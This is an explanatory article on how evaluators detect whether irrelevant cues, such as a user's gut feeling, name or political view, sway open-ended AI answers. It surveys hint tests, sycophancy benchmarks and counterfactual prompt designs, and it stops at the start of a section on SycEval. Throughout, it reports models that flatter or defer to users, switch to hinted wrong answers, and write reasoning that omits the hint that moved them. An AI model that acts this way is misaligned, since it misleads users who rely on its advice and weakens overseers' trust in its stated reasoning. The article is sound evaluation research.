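# Detecting the influence of irrelevant cues on open-ended AI answers that have no correct answer

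## Why influence is hard to detect when there is no correct answer

An AI language model can change its answer because of a *cue*, a part of the prompt that, by the evaluator's stated standard, should not change the substance of the answer. A cue might be the user's own hunch, a name that suggests a sex or an ethnicity, or a remark about how the user votes. Cues matter most in everyday use, where a person sees one reply and can't see what a slightly different message would have produced.

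Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job and open a bakery, and a second version of the message adds "my gut says yes". The first reply discusses savings and rent and suggests trying a weekend market stall before resigning. The second covers the same ground but then urges the user to go ahead. The added words may have caused the difference, but the model might also have given the encouraging reply to the first message on another try. Neither reply is wrong, since nobody has the correct answer to the user's question. A free-text reply like this, with no list of options to choose from, is an *open-ended answer*. Researchers developed the standard way to detect a cue's influence using a very different kind of question.

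### The hint test on multiple-choice questions

The usual test uses multiple-choice exam questions with one correct answer. The evaluator asks the model each question twice, first without a hint and then with a hint toward a wrong option. The evaluator then counts how often the model switches to the hinted option, using only the questions it answered correctly without the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the answers or an answer credited to an authority. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) then added six types of hint to questions from MMLU (exam questions across 57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Both studies mainly examined whether the reasoning a model writes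 before its answer mentions the hint. To test this, an evaluator must first know that the hint changed the answer.

Young's own version covers 12 models and 498 questions with four options each. For each question, Young randomly picks one of the three wrong options as the target, and all six hints point to it. One hint says that a Stanford professor believes the target is right, and another presents it as the answer from a key obtained without authorization. Young counts a hint as influential only if the model's answer changes to the target when the hint is added. By that count, the hints changed between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers, depending on the model. Unlike the usual design, Young's keeps questions that the model got wrong without a hint, so a change from one wrong option to another counts too. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) still uses the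 basic design, with six types of cue that each point to a wrong option and the uncued question as the reference.

### Gold labels and fixed lists

Exam questions have a *gold label*, an agreed correct answer against which an evaluator can score a reply, and the bakery question does not. With a gold label, the evaluator can make the cue point to an answer that is certainly wrong, and can discard questions the model struggled with even without the cue. If a model picks the right option and then switches to the professor's wrong one, ignorance is probably not the reason. The evaluator also knows that the switch made the answer worse, which is open to argument in the bakery case because a gut feeling might be a fair thing for an adviser to take into account.

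The other is the fixed list of options. A program can read the chosen letter, so "the same answer" has an exact meaning. The list also helps estimate how often a chance change would look like influence. If a model's changes of answer were unrelated to the hint and spread evenly over the three remaining options, a third of them would match the hint. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) reduces its questions to two options, one correct and one a distractor, so any change that a cue causes must go either toward the cue or away from it. On MMLU questions, one set of the paper's cues changed the answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 35% of the time on average, and a second set did so 16% of the time.

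An evaluator can test for a cue's influence without knowing the correct answer, as long as the model chooses from a fixed list of options. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) first record which option the model chooses, then hint at a different one picked at random. The same procedure would work on a question of taste if it came with a list of options.

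*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training models to reason and tests it on puzzles that each have one known solution. The researchers keep the puzzles that the model solves unaided and add a hint toward a wrong solution. They have the model answer in free text instead of choosing from a list because this makes a lucky guess at the hinted answer less likely. In one puzzle, the sequence is −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the next number is 1. When a hint gave the answer as 0, all seven versions of the model changed their answer from 1 to 0.

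The evaluation group METR had the same worry about guessing, so for *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), its researchers replaced multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. They kept problems that the model failed in all ten tries, then gave it a clue to the right answer instead of a wrong one, so that a correct reply almost certainly came from the clue. This method also depends on a gold label, because without one no answer can count as a failure.

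Free-text replies can still be marked right or wrong when a reference answer exists, because a second language model can compare the two. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends this method over multiple choice. It also found that a grading model agreed poorly with human graders when it had no reference answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put one day's news questions to six models as both multiple choice and free text, with three grading models checking the free-text replies against gold answers. Free text was harder, lowering accuracy by 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-4o-mini, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

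### Questions with no known answer

Advice, feedback on a draft, moral judgements and political opinions have no reference answer to check them against. Research on *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user, has to cover both questions that have a reference answer and questions that don't. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy arises in training, uses three existing benchmarks. In the first, a user pushes back against an answer to a factual question. The second presents a user's background and beliefs and offers the model two stances to choose from. The third includes 3,027 open-ended requests for advice and doesn't need a correct answer.

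One way around the problem is to find a stand-in for the gold label. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses posts from "Am I the Asshole?", an online forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Among the posts where readers decided against the poster, it keeps the 100 with the most votes for that verdict, and the model must answer A or B. A cue suggesting that the poster was not in the wrong then works much like a hint toward a wrong option. This is sensible, but it selects the moral questions that come closest to having a correct answer and would exclude the bakery question.

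Another way is to impose the fixed list but do without the label. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that most models, by default, often reply that both courses of action are possible, so its prompts tell the model to be brief and to commit to one recommendation. But this instruction changes the behavior being studied. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews earlier work on forced choice and finds disagreement even about the direction of the change. In one study, the models' survey choices drifted toward randomness after a correction for the order and labelling of the options; in another, the effects of culture grew stronger once the closed list was removed. An effect that appears when the model must say "quit" or "stay" may therefore be larger or smaller in the reply a user would ordinarily get. A one-word verdict also misses changes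 in the rest of the reply. For example, the gut feeling might leave the recommendation unchanged but move the warning about savings from the first paragraph to the last.

When a model can answer freely, someone has to read its answers to judge whether a cue influenced them. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (2026) took dilemmas that offered two options and replaced the closing question with "What do you suggest?" Its researchers then had to check the answers by hand for signs of bias. Numerical answers are a partial exception because, unlike advice about a bakery, they can be averaged and compared even by someone who doesn't know the true figure. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models estimated quantities while the prompt mentioned a bet with a good or a bad cause at stake, and the estimates of every model in the study shifted with the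 bet.

Researchers can also replace the step that keeps only correctly answered questions. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, wrote scenarios about politics, ethics and similar matters, each with two opposing sides. In one, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt reveals that the user leans to one side, and a matching prompt without the cue serves as a control. Gema and colleagues count a cued answer only if it takes a stance and the model's answer to the control did not. This requires the model to be undecided without the cue instead of correct, so no gold label is needed.

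The substitute is weaker evidence of influence, though. Pooled over 15 models, the answers took the user's side at rates between 0.43 and 0.58, depending on how the cue reached the model. The design cues both sides equally often, so a model that ignored the cue but still took a side would match it in up to about half of those answers. The observed rates are too close to that figure to establish influence on their own. Correcting for such chance matches is simple arithmetic with exam questions, but here the evaluator needs to know how often the model would have taken each side without the cue, which requires more than one control answer.

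### From one answer to many

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. If one token is three times as probable as another at temperature 1, it is nine times as probable at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

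Many hint tests, including Young's, run at temperature zero. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but a single answer can overstate or understate a cue's influence. Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no" about the bakery. At temperature zero, a cue that raises the probability of "yes" from 49% to 51% changes the answer, while a cue that raises it from 51% to 95% doesn't.

At temperatures above zero, a model can give different replies to the same prompt. Each prompt therefore has a *distribution of answers*, meaning the replies the model might give and how likely each one is. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a hint as shifting this distribution for a multiple-choice question, sometimes without the model's written reasoning ever mentioning the hint. An evaluator can't observe the distribution directly, so they estimate it by sampling many replies.

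Suppose that a model, again limited to "Yes" or "No" about the bakery, answers "No" 14 times and "Yes" once in 15 samples of the neutral prompt, the version without the cue. With "my gut says yes" added, it answers "Yes" in 4 of 5 samples. A *significance test* calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be by chance if the cue had no effect. That probability is the *p-value*. Here, five of the twenty answers are "Yes". If five answers were picked at random from the twenty, they would include at least four of the "Yes" answers in 76 of the 15,504 possible selections, so the p-value is about 0.005. Many researchers treat anything below 0.05 as significant, but a low p-value does not measure how large or important an effect is.

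The calculation was easy because the answers were "Yes" and "No". Twenty replies about a bakery are twenty different texts, and the evaluator has to turn them into labels or numbers before comparing them. One way is to use a *judge*, a language model that labels or compares answers according to written instructions. In *SyPS* (2026), a study of how sycophancy varies with the wording of a prompt, the judge reads a reply to a request for advice and assigns a 1 if the reply endorses the user's framing and a 0 if it gives a more independent assessment. Another way is to use an *embedding*, a list of numbers, often hundreds, that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Two replies that both recommend a trial season at the market should have nearby embeddings even if their wording differs, and the evaluator can measure whether replies to prompts with the cue lie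 apart from replies to prompts without it.

The methods for open-ended answers fall into three families. With prompt pairs, the evaluator writes two messages that are identical except that one includes "my gut says yes", and perhaps another that says "my gut says no". With answer comparison, the evaluator uses judges or embeddings to measure how far the replies to one message differ from the replies to the other. With attribution, the evaluator starts from a single reply that a user has already received and tries to establish how much of its encouragement came from "my gut says yes".

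## What it means for a cue to influence an answer

A cue influences an answer if adding it to the prompt makes some replies more likely and others less likely. In symbols, the evaluator compares two distributions,

P(answer | prompt) and P(answer | prompt + cue),

where the bar means "given". If the distributions are identical, the cue has no influence on the answer to that question. Otherwise, the difference between them is the *shift*.

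Suppose an evaluator sorts many replies to the bakery question by their advice. Without the cue, 20% urge the user to go ahead, 60% weigh both sides without recommending anything, and 20% advise against it. With "my gut says yes" added, the figures are 45%, 45% and 10%. This is a large shift, since the share of replies urging the user to go ahead rises by 25 percentage points.

Comparing one reply from each prompt would hardly reveal the cue's influence. The two replies give different kinds of advice 62% of the time, but two replies to the neutral prompt also differ 56% of the time. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) explains that each reply is one draw from a distribution, so two replies may differ only by chance. It therefore defines a model's sensitivity to an edit as a discrepancy between the distributions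 of replies to the original and edited prompts, which requires no correct answers. At temperature zero, a difference does show that the added words affected the reply, but a harmless rewording might have changed it too.

Influence here means causation. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026), which introduces a measure of sycophancy, argues that the usual definition of sycophancy is already causal: a sycophantic model would have answered the same content differently if the user had taken a different stance. One flattering reply can't establish this, because the model might encourage every would-be baker, whatever their stance. An evaluator can test for influence by adding the cue and changing nothing else. The resulting shift in the answer is the effect of the added words, but not necessarily of the idea they express. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) points out that every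 edit changes the language of the message along with the thing being studied. For example, adding "My gut says yes" reports a feeling, but it also makes the message longer and chattier.

### Four claims about a changed answer

"The cue changed the answer" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the distribution of answers changed at all. This is almost always true, since the model computes its probabilities from the whole prompt and nearly any added word will change them slightly. To support the claim, an evaluator needs many replies to each prompt and a significance test. With enough replies the test will detect trivial differences, so a positive result alone isn't very interesting, and a negative result may only mean that the evaluator sampled too few replies.

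A stronger claim is that the answers changed in meaning. Rauba and colleagues give the example of two medical replies that both suggest targeted radiation therapy, one in the passive voice and one in the active. A model might produce these with quite different probabilities, but a patient would learn the same thing from both. To test the stronger claim, the evaluator needs a measure that ignores such differences in wording, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that measure. Rauba and colleagues note that if the test finds nothing, the evaluator has only failed to find a shift that the measure can detect, and the distributions may still differ.

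The third claim is that the answers moved in a named direction, such as toward more approval of the user's plan. To test this, the evaluator needs a scale, ideally chosen before seeing the results, and a way to place each reply on it. Answers can change in meaning without a *directional shift* of this kind. For example, the cue might make some replies more approving and others less, leaving the average approval unchanged.

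A cue can also push answers steadily in one direction yet leave most of them unchanged. Yang and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-32B short biographies of professors and nurses, swapped the sex of the person described, and asked for the person's profession. The swap changed the model's choice only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. Yet swapping a biography from male to female cut the odds of "professor" by roughly 40%. The model usually favored one profession so heavily that this shift didn't change its choice.

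A user is most likely to care about the last claim, that *this* reply would have been different without the cue. The two distributions are not enough to establish it. In the bakery example, encouragement rose from 20% to 45%, so at least 25 of every 45 encouraging replies would not have been encouraging without the gut feeling, but the percentages don't show which ones. To identify them, an evaluator needs evidence about how the same random draws would have come out under the neutral prompt, and sampling fresh replies doesn't provide it.

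### When is a cue irrelevant?

An answer can be influenced by a cue without being faulty. A good adviser's answer should depend on the user's savings, for example. Influence is a problem when the cue is irrelevant, but "irrelevant" is harder to defend than it seems. An evaluator who uses the word is claiming both that the cue carries no information about the question and that it doesn't express a preference the model ought to serve. Calling the cue mere pressure requires both claims to be true.

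Take information first. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, argue that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much a gut feeling might be worth. Suppose that half of new bakeries survive three years. Suppose also that 60% of the owners who will survive had a good feeling at the start, against 50% of those who will fail. For an owner with a good feeling, the chance of survival is then

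(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

On these invented figures, a model should raise its estimate from 50% to about 55%. Staying at 50% would ignore weak evidence, and moving to 80% would give it far too much weight. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes sycophancy about facts in much the same way, as giving the user's assertion more weight than its evidence deserves. On this view, few opinions are wholly irrelevant, and the fault is in shifting further than the small amount they justify.

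Bhalla and Gligorić distinguish more sharply between a model that revises its answer because of new evidence or a good argument, which they consider rational, and one that revises it because the user sounds certain, which they consider a response to social pressure. Their cues add no facts. In one set, the prompt contains a forum post about a personal conflict, followed by a remark such as "I'm certain" that the poster was in the wrong. The distinction works well there because the speaker seems to know nothing about the conflict beyond what is in the post. It works less well for the baker, who knows how they cope with debt and with getting up at three in the morning. A speaker's certainty can be evidence when the speaker could know something relevant that the prompt leaves out.

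Researchers disagree more openly about stated expertise. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) classifies "As an expert, I believe..." as pressure. It counts a user's explanation of how the body processes a drug as evidence, but not the statement "As a doctor, you should agree with me." Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, count a source's reliability as part of the support for a claim. When they told models how often a source had been right before, the models followed the more accurate sources more often, which seems sensible. A credential probably counts as evidence on matters it covers, though it should count for much less once the user has explained the reasoning behind the claim.

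Changing who holds an opinion can help separate the information it carries from deference to the user. Atwell and colleagues ask a model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with the opinion of an unnamed third party, then with the same opinion as the user's own. They attribute the extra shift when the opinion is the user's to sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) applies the same idea to evidence, presenting identical content once as a reference note and once after the words "I think". This control works best for impersonal questions. When users ask about their own bakery, their gut feeling is more informative than a stranger's, so a model may give it more weight without being sycophantic.

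A cue can also be relevant because it shows what the user wants. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gives an example (OpenAI, 2025). A user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", a name shared by several teams, and the model's memory shows that this user follows the baseball team in San Francisco, so answering about that team serves the user well. OpenAI announced a revised Spec in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision added a subsection on how models should use conversations and memories to understand people's intentions and preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the revised Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

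Tests of sycophancy can easily mistake helpful adaptation to the user for flattery. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) warn of this in tests that give the user a persona, such as "I am a 38-year-old PhD candidate", and then check whether the answers adapt to it.

A cue is irrelevant only to a particular question, for a particular feature of the answer, and under a stated standard. Before running the test, an evaluator should be able to name the feature and explain why it should be the same with and without the cue.

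### Substance and manner

The substance of an answer usually matters more than its manner. Substance includes the factual claims, the recommendation, the risks mentioned and how serious they sound. Manner covers warmth, vocabulary, length and how much background the reply explains. OpenAI's 2025 document relies on this distinction. It allows the model to acknowledge or empathize with a stance the user adds to a question, but the model "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user".

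Changes in manner can be hard to distinguish from changes in substance. Shortening a reply changes only its manner, unless the shorter version drops something like the warning about savings. Moving the warning to the end removes no claim, but a hurried reader may miss it. An evaluator can list what each reply asserts and recommends, and treat any difference between the lists as a change in substance. The evaluator still has to decide whether to include emphasis in the lists. For advice it probably should be included, since mentioning a risk first can lead to a different decision than mentioning it in passing.

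### Five hard cases

"My gut says yes" matters to whether this person should open a bakery, because wanting to do something is a reason to do it and may help a person stick with it. It has no bearing on what an oven costs or how many bakeries close in their first year. An evaluator could fairly require the cost estimates and the list of risks to stay the same, but should allow the recommendation to move a little.

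The cue "I am a nurse" is irrelevant to a question about a bakery's prospects. In a question about medication, it is a good reason to use clinical terms and skip the basics. It may even justify different advice, since a nurse can carry out checks that most people can't. But it doesn't justify leaving out a dangerous drug interaction that the user has shown no sign of knowing about. A test that adds "I am a nurse" to medical questions and counts every change as undue influence would fail to separate the justified changes from the unjustified ones.

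A user's name is different, because it can carry information that the model still shouldn't use. Names correlate with sex, age and country, and through them with many other things. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 document, a user submits the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem twice, once as Mike's and once as Maria's, and the model must give both the same score to be fair. Even if people named Mike wrote slightly better proofs on average, a marker who has the proof should ignore that. In other requests the name is clearly relevant, as when the user wants a letter signed or needs the right grammatical gender in Spanish.

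Whether a user's stated political view should change the content of an answer depends on whether the user is only disclosing the view or asking the model to argue for it. In "I vote Green. Would rent control lower rents here?", the user's vote gives the model no information about rents, so the model should present the same evidence to a conservative. The view may reasonably affect the manner of the reply, such as which objections it explains at length. "Write me the Green case for rent control" is a request for one side, which OpenAI explicitly allows the model to write, so a one-sided essay in response is not a sign of undue influence.

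A plea for reassurance is hard to judge because the user has openly said what they want. In OpenAI's document, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The approved reply is sympathetic but makes no prediction. The rejected one is "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry", which OpenAI treats as a lie told to reduce the user's anxiety. But when another user asks if it's all right to celebrate Independence Day, the approved reply begins "Absolutely!" By this standard, a reply to a plea can be warmer and can put true comfort first, but it should not state a higher chance of a good outcome than it would have without the plea. Someone who thinks kindness sometimes justifies a white lie would use a different standard and count a different number of failures in the same replies.

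### Dependence and distortion

One objection is that, without a correct answer to compare them with, nobody can say which of the two answers is distorted. The neutral reply about the bakery may have been too cautious, and the gut feeling may have moved the model toward the advice a wise friend would have given.

The objection is correct, but the method only needs to show that the answer depends on the cue, and comparing the distributions does that. Mohsin and colleagues therefore treat the model's answer without pressure as "an *anchor*, not a truth label". Yang and colleagues likewise note that their tests can show that a model is especially sensitive to a patient's gender, but not whether that sensitivity is appropriate, as it sometimes is.

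To call the dependence wrong, the evaluator has to add a normative premise, such as "identical proofs deserve identical scores". With that premise, the missing gold label matters less. If the same proof gets 5 under Mike's name and 4.5 under Maria's, at least one score is wrong, and a teacher can know this without having marked the proof. This doesn't show which score to correct. On a question of taste, there may be no right answer, so the objection has to be that the user asked for advice and the AI repeated the user's own opinion.

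The premise would be needed even if there were a gold label. Shapira and colleagues hold that whether a model should have changed its answer depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer was correct. Good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true. A model that switches from a wrong answer to the correct one merely because the user insisted will score higher on a test, even though it had no good reason to switch.

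Researchers have supplied the premise in different ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test in which annotations record how valid each user claim is, how much is at stake and how open the question is, so that the grader can tell appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting. Atwell and colleagues test for coherence instead. They ask a model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate what the model's revised estimate should be, and compare it with the estimate the model gives. This method needs no correct answer, but it sets a modest standard, since a model can be coherent even if it starts from ridiculous estimates. One result also supports the objection, because in models that react too little to evidence, a push toward the user's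 opinion can accidentally bring the estimate closer to the coherent one.

Dependence on a cue also doesn't reveal a motive. The word *sycophancy* suggests an attempt to win approval, and Batzner and colleagues recommend a plainer term such as "response alignment" when a study hasn't measured how people perceive the replies. Shapira and colleagues tested the motive on factual questions by telling models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by similar amounts in both conditions, so the models didn't seem to be trying to win the user's approval.

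An evaluator who treats all dependence as bad will also reward models that ignore relevant information. Bhalla and Gligorić acknowledge that a model that ignored everything its users say would do well on their measure without being useful. Mohsin and colleagues guard against this by requiring answers to stay the same under pressure but change when the evidence in the prompt changes. Shapira and colleagues' tests show that the problem can arise with current models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so a measure that penalizes all dependence would strongly favor Opus. But when a more credible source made the same suggestions, half of which were correct, Opus still adopted only 27% of them, against 98% for Sonnet.

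## Building pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue

Two prompts that are identical except for the cue form a *counterfactual pair*. Either one prompt is neutral, or the two contain *opposed cues*, which push the answer in opposite directions. Suppose a model endorses the bakery plan in 40% of its replies to the neutral prompt, 60% with "my gut says yes" and 30% with "my gut says no", and the evaluator samples enough replies to ignore chance. The evaluator's conclusions will depend on which of these rates they measure.

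### A neutral prompt and a cued one

Most research on sycophancy compares a neutral prompt with a version that adds the user's bias, preference or mistake, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). *SyPS* compares one neutral prompt with seven variants of the same situation. In six of them, the user adds a line with a particular tone, such as confident, hesitant or distressed. The seventh tells the model to judge independently. *SyPS* measures each variant's effect by subtracting the neutral prompt's result from the variant's.

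In the bakery example, the effect of "my gut says yes" is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points. A user would probably want this figure most, because it compares the advice they got with the advice they would have got without the remark. But it doesn't show that the *yes* mattered. The model may have become more encouraging because the message sounded personal, in which case "my gut says no" would have made it more encouraging too.

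In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave models 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Adding this information made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to say yes, on average across all the groups. Comparing one group with the version that omits race and gender would therefore mix the effect of belonging to that group with the effect of mentioning any group.

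### Two opposed cues

With opposed cues, the bakery gap is 60 − 30 = 30 points. Both messages mention a gut feeling in the same place and the same number of words, so the gap must come from changing "yes" to "no".

Bhalla and Gligorić build their measure, SWAY, on opposed cues and use no neutral prompt. They restrict the model to one-word answers and take the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates. For the bakery, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

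log₁₀(0.60 / 0.30) ≈ 0.30.

A ratio can mislead if the report omits the rates behind it. Endorsement rates of 2% and 1% would also score 0.30, even though the cue would change very few replies. The score also depends on which answer the evaluator counts. If the evaluator counts replies that don't endorse the plan, the rates are 70% and 40%, and the score is 0.24.

Opposed cues can also help distinguish agreement with the user from a settled opinion. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) had a user state one view to Llama-3-8B and, in a separate conversation, the opposite view. The model agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than movies, but it usually disagreed when the user preferred movies, so its agreement seems to reflect a preference for books rather than flattery. On cats and dogs, it agreed with whichever the user preferred.

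In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) used opposed cues to study open-ended advice. They wrote two opposing positions for each of 220 contested questions and asked for advice twice, first as a user who leaned toward one position and then as a user who leaned toward the other. Two judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favored the side the model picked when forced to choose. The average of the two scores measures the influence of the model's own position, and half their difference measures the influence of the user's. If the replies score +3 and −1, the model's influence is 1 and the user's is 2.

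Opposed cues can't show how the model would have answered with no cue. If the rate is 60% with encouragement and 30% with doubt, the neutral rate could be 60%, with only the doubt having an effect, or 30%, with only the encouragement having one. Nor can the average of the two rates be taken as the neutral rate. In the example, the average is 45% and the neutral rate is 40%. The average that Pradhan and colleagues calculate has the same limitation, because it combines the model's own inclination with any effect that both of the user's leanings share. Their forced choice shows which side the model prefers, but not how far its advice would have leaned if the user had expressed no view.

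### All three prompts together

The three invented models below show why it helps to collect all three figures.

| Invented model | Neutral | "Gut says yes" | "Gut says no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the gut feeling | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| Encouraged by any gut feeling | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Discouraged by doubt | 60% | 60% | 30% |

An evaluator who compares only the neutral prompt with "gut says yes" finds a 20-point rise both in the model that follows the gut feeling and in the one that any gut feeling encourages. Comparing only the two opposed cues gives a 30-point gap both for the model that follows the gut feeling and for the one that only doubt affects. It gives no gap for the model that any gut feeling encourages, so the evaluator might conclude that the cues do nothing, when either one raises endorsement by 20 points.

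A real cue and its opposite can shift answers in the same direction. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked five models to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, and added reviews of features outside the list, such as packaging. Praise for the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19.24 percentage points, and criticism of the same product raised it by 17.10. A test that only swapped praise for criticism would have found a difference of about two points and missed most of the influence. The models were choosing between two products, and the correct choice was known, but an open-ended recommendation could plausibly shift in the same way.

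With all three figures, the evaluator can also split the bakery result into a part that both cues share and a part that depends on direction. The cued rates average 45%, five points above neutral, and each lies 15 points from that average:

60 = 40 + 5 + 15 and 30 = 40 + 5 − 15.

The five points could be the effect of mentioning any gut feeling, or the model may give more weight to a "yes" than to a "no". Both explanations fit the same numbers. A fourth prompt with an undirected remark, such as "my gut can't decide", would help distinguish them. If it produced 45%, the first explanation would be more likely.

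Zheng and colleagues included neutral text as a control when they tested how opinions taken from Reddit affect models' choices. Each model chose between two options with no added text, with a neutral passage, or with a passage supporting one of the options. Each choice had two neutral passages, one on the topic and one off it. On questions about working arrangements, neutral text alone raised the preference for remote work by 7.87 points. When measured from this baseline instead of the no-text one, opinions in favor of remote work had a smaller effect and opinions in favor of the office had a larger one. The gap between the opposed opinions stayed at 27.83 points because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

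The neutral prompt also shows whether the model already has an opinion that the cue would have to overcome. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), other language models simulate users who agree, disagree or take no side. The success rates of the strongest and weakest simulated users differed by 6.3 percentage points when the tested model started out neutral, and by 12.4 points when it already held an opinion. An evaluator who keeps only questions on which the model starts out neutral will therefore underestimate how much the persuader's skill matters.

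### Crossing the cue with wording and position

A result from one wording of the cue in one position may not hold for other wordings or positions. In a *crossed design*, the evaluator combines every direction of the cue with every wording and position. For the bakery, two directions, three wordings and two positions make 12 cued prompts, or 13 with the neutral one. At 20 replies per prompt, that is 260 replies about a single bakery.

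Suppose the gap between the opposed cues averages 30 points across these prompts, but is 45 when the gut feeling comes at the end of the message and 15 when it comes at the start. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. An evaluator who tested only the final position would report 45 points as the influence of a gut feeling.

The number of prompts grows quickly as more features are varied. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026), a study of debates between language models, gives one debater three possible positions, two styles of persuasion and two wordings of the statement under debate. Running each of the 12 combinations ten times with each of four pairings of models makes 480 debates.

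Crossing can also balance out features that the evaluator isn't studying. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes between two people, each with both sides' full accounts. They made four versions of each dispute, changing only which account belonged to the user and which came first. Averaging over the two orders removes any general preference for the first account. Both models they tested favored the user's side on average, although GPT-4.1 sided against the user in some disputes.

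This design is unusually well controlled because every version contains the same facts. But the model had to answer "You" or "Them", and siding with the user always meant answering "You". A model that merely favored the word "You" would appear to favor the user.

### Why no edit changes only one thing

A user can express a gut feeling by writing "my gut says yes", "I have a good feeling about this" or "deep down I know it's right". Suppose that endorsement is 60% with the first sentence, 50% with the second and 72% with the third. The effect of adding any one of these sentences is clear, but there is no single "effect of the user's gut feeling" because the effect depends on the wording.

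The assumption that fails here is that every version of a *treatment*, meaning whatever the experimenter changes, produces the same outcome. Causal inference researchers call this *treatment variation irrelevance*. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding". Some mothers who start continue for three months, others stop sooner, and some feed the milk from a bottle, so the same treatment may lead to different infant weights. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that when versions differ like this, a person has no single outcome under the treatment, and estimates of its effect become unstable.

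Every edit to a prompt changes the language as well as the cue, so Yang and colleagues call such an edit a *compound treatment*. Even replacing "yes" with "no" changes more than the feeling. Someone who asks about opening a bakery but whose gut feeling is "no" may seem to be under pressure from a partner or looking for permission to drop the idea. The model could respond to that impression instead of the feeling.

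Yang and colleagues list three remedies from causal inference. One is to define the treatment more narrowly, until the remaining differences between its versions no longer matter. For example, the evaluator could study the effect of ending a message with the exact words "my gut says yes". This treatment is precise, but the result would be little evidence about users who phrase the cue differently.

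An evaluator can also express the cue in many ways and check that the effect is stable. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) did this with factual claims, using 32 prompts for each claim that ranged from skeptical to credulous. Its score measures how far the support in a model's reply moves with the user's apparent belief. A score of 0 means the support doesn't move, and a score of 20 means it moves about a fifth as far as the user's belief. Two language models wrote the prompts, and the tested models ranked nearly the same on either model's prompts. But in ordinary conversation, every tested model scored between 8 and 22 points higher on the prompts by GPT-5.4-mini than on those by Gemini 3 Flash. Scores for the leading models ranged only from about 0 to 28, so an evaluator could trust the ranking much more than any single score.

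The remaining remedy is to accept that the versions differ and work out when an average over them is meaningful. For the bakery, the evaluator might weight each wording by how often real users write it, and the average would then change if users wrote differently. Yang and colleagues take a version of this approach by testing whether the cue changes answers more than a harmless paraphrase does.

### What an audit found in SycEval

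The SycEval benchmark (Fanous et al., 2025) shows how a template can change two things at once without anyone noticing. It asks a model a question, objects to the answer and records whether the model changes its answer. SycEval is still in use, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* relies on it for its factual questions.

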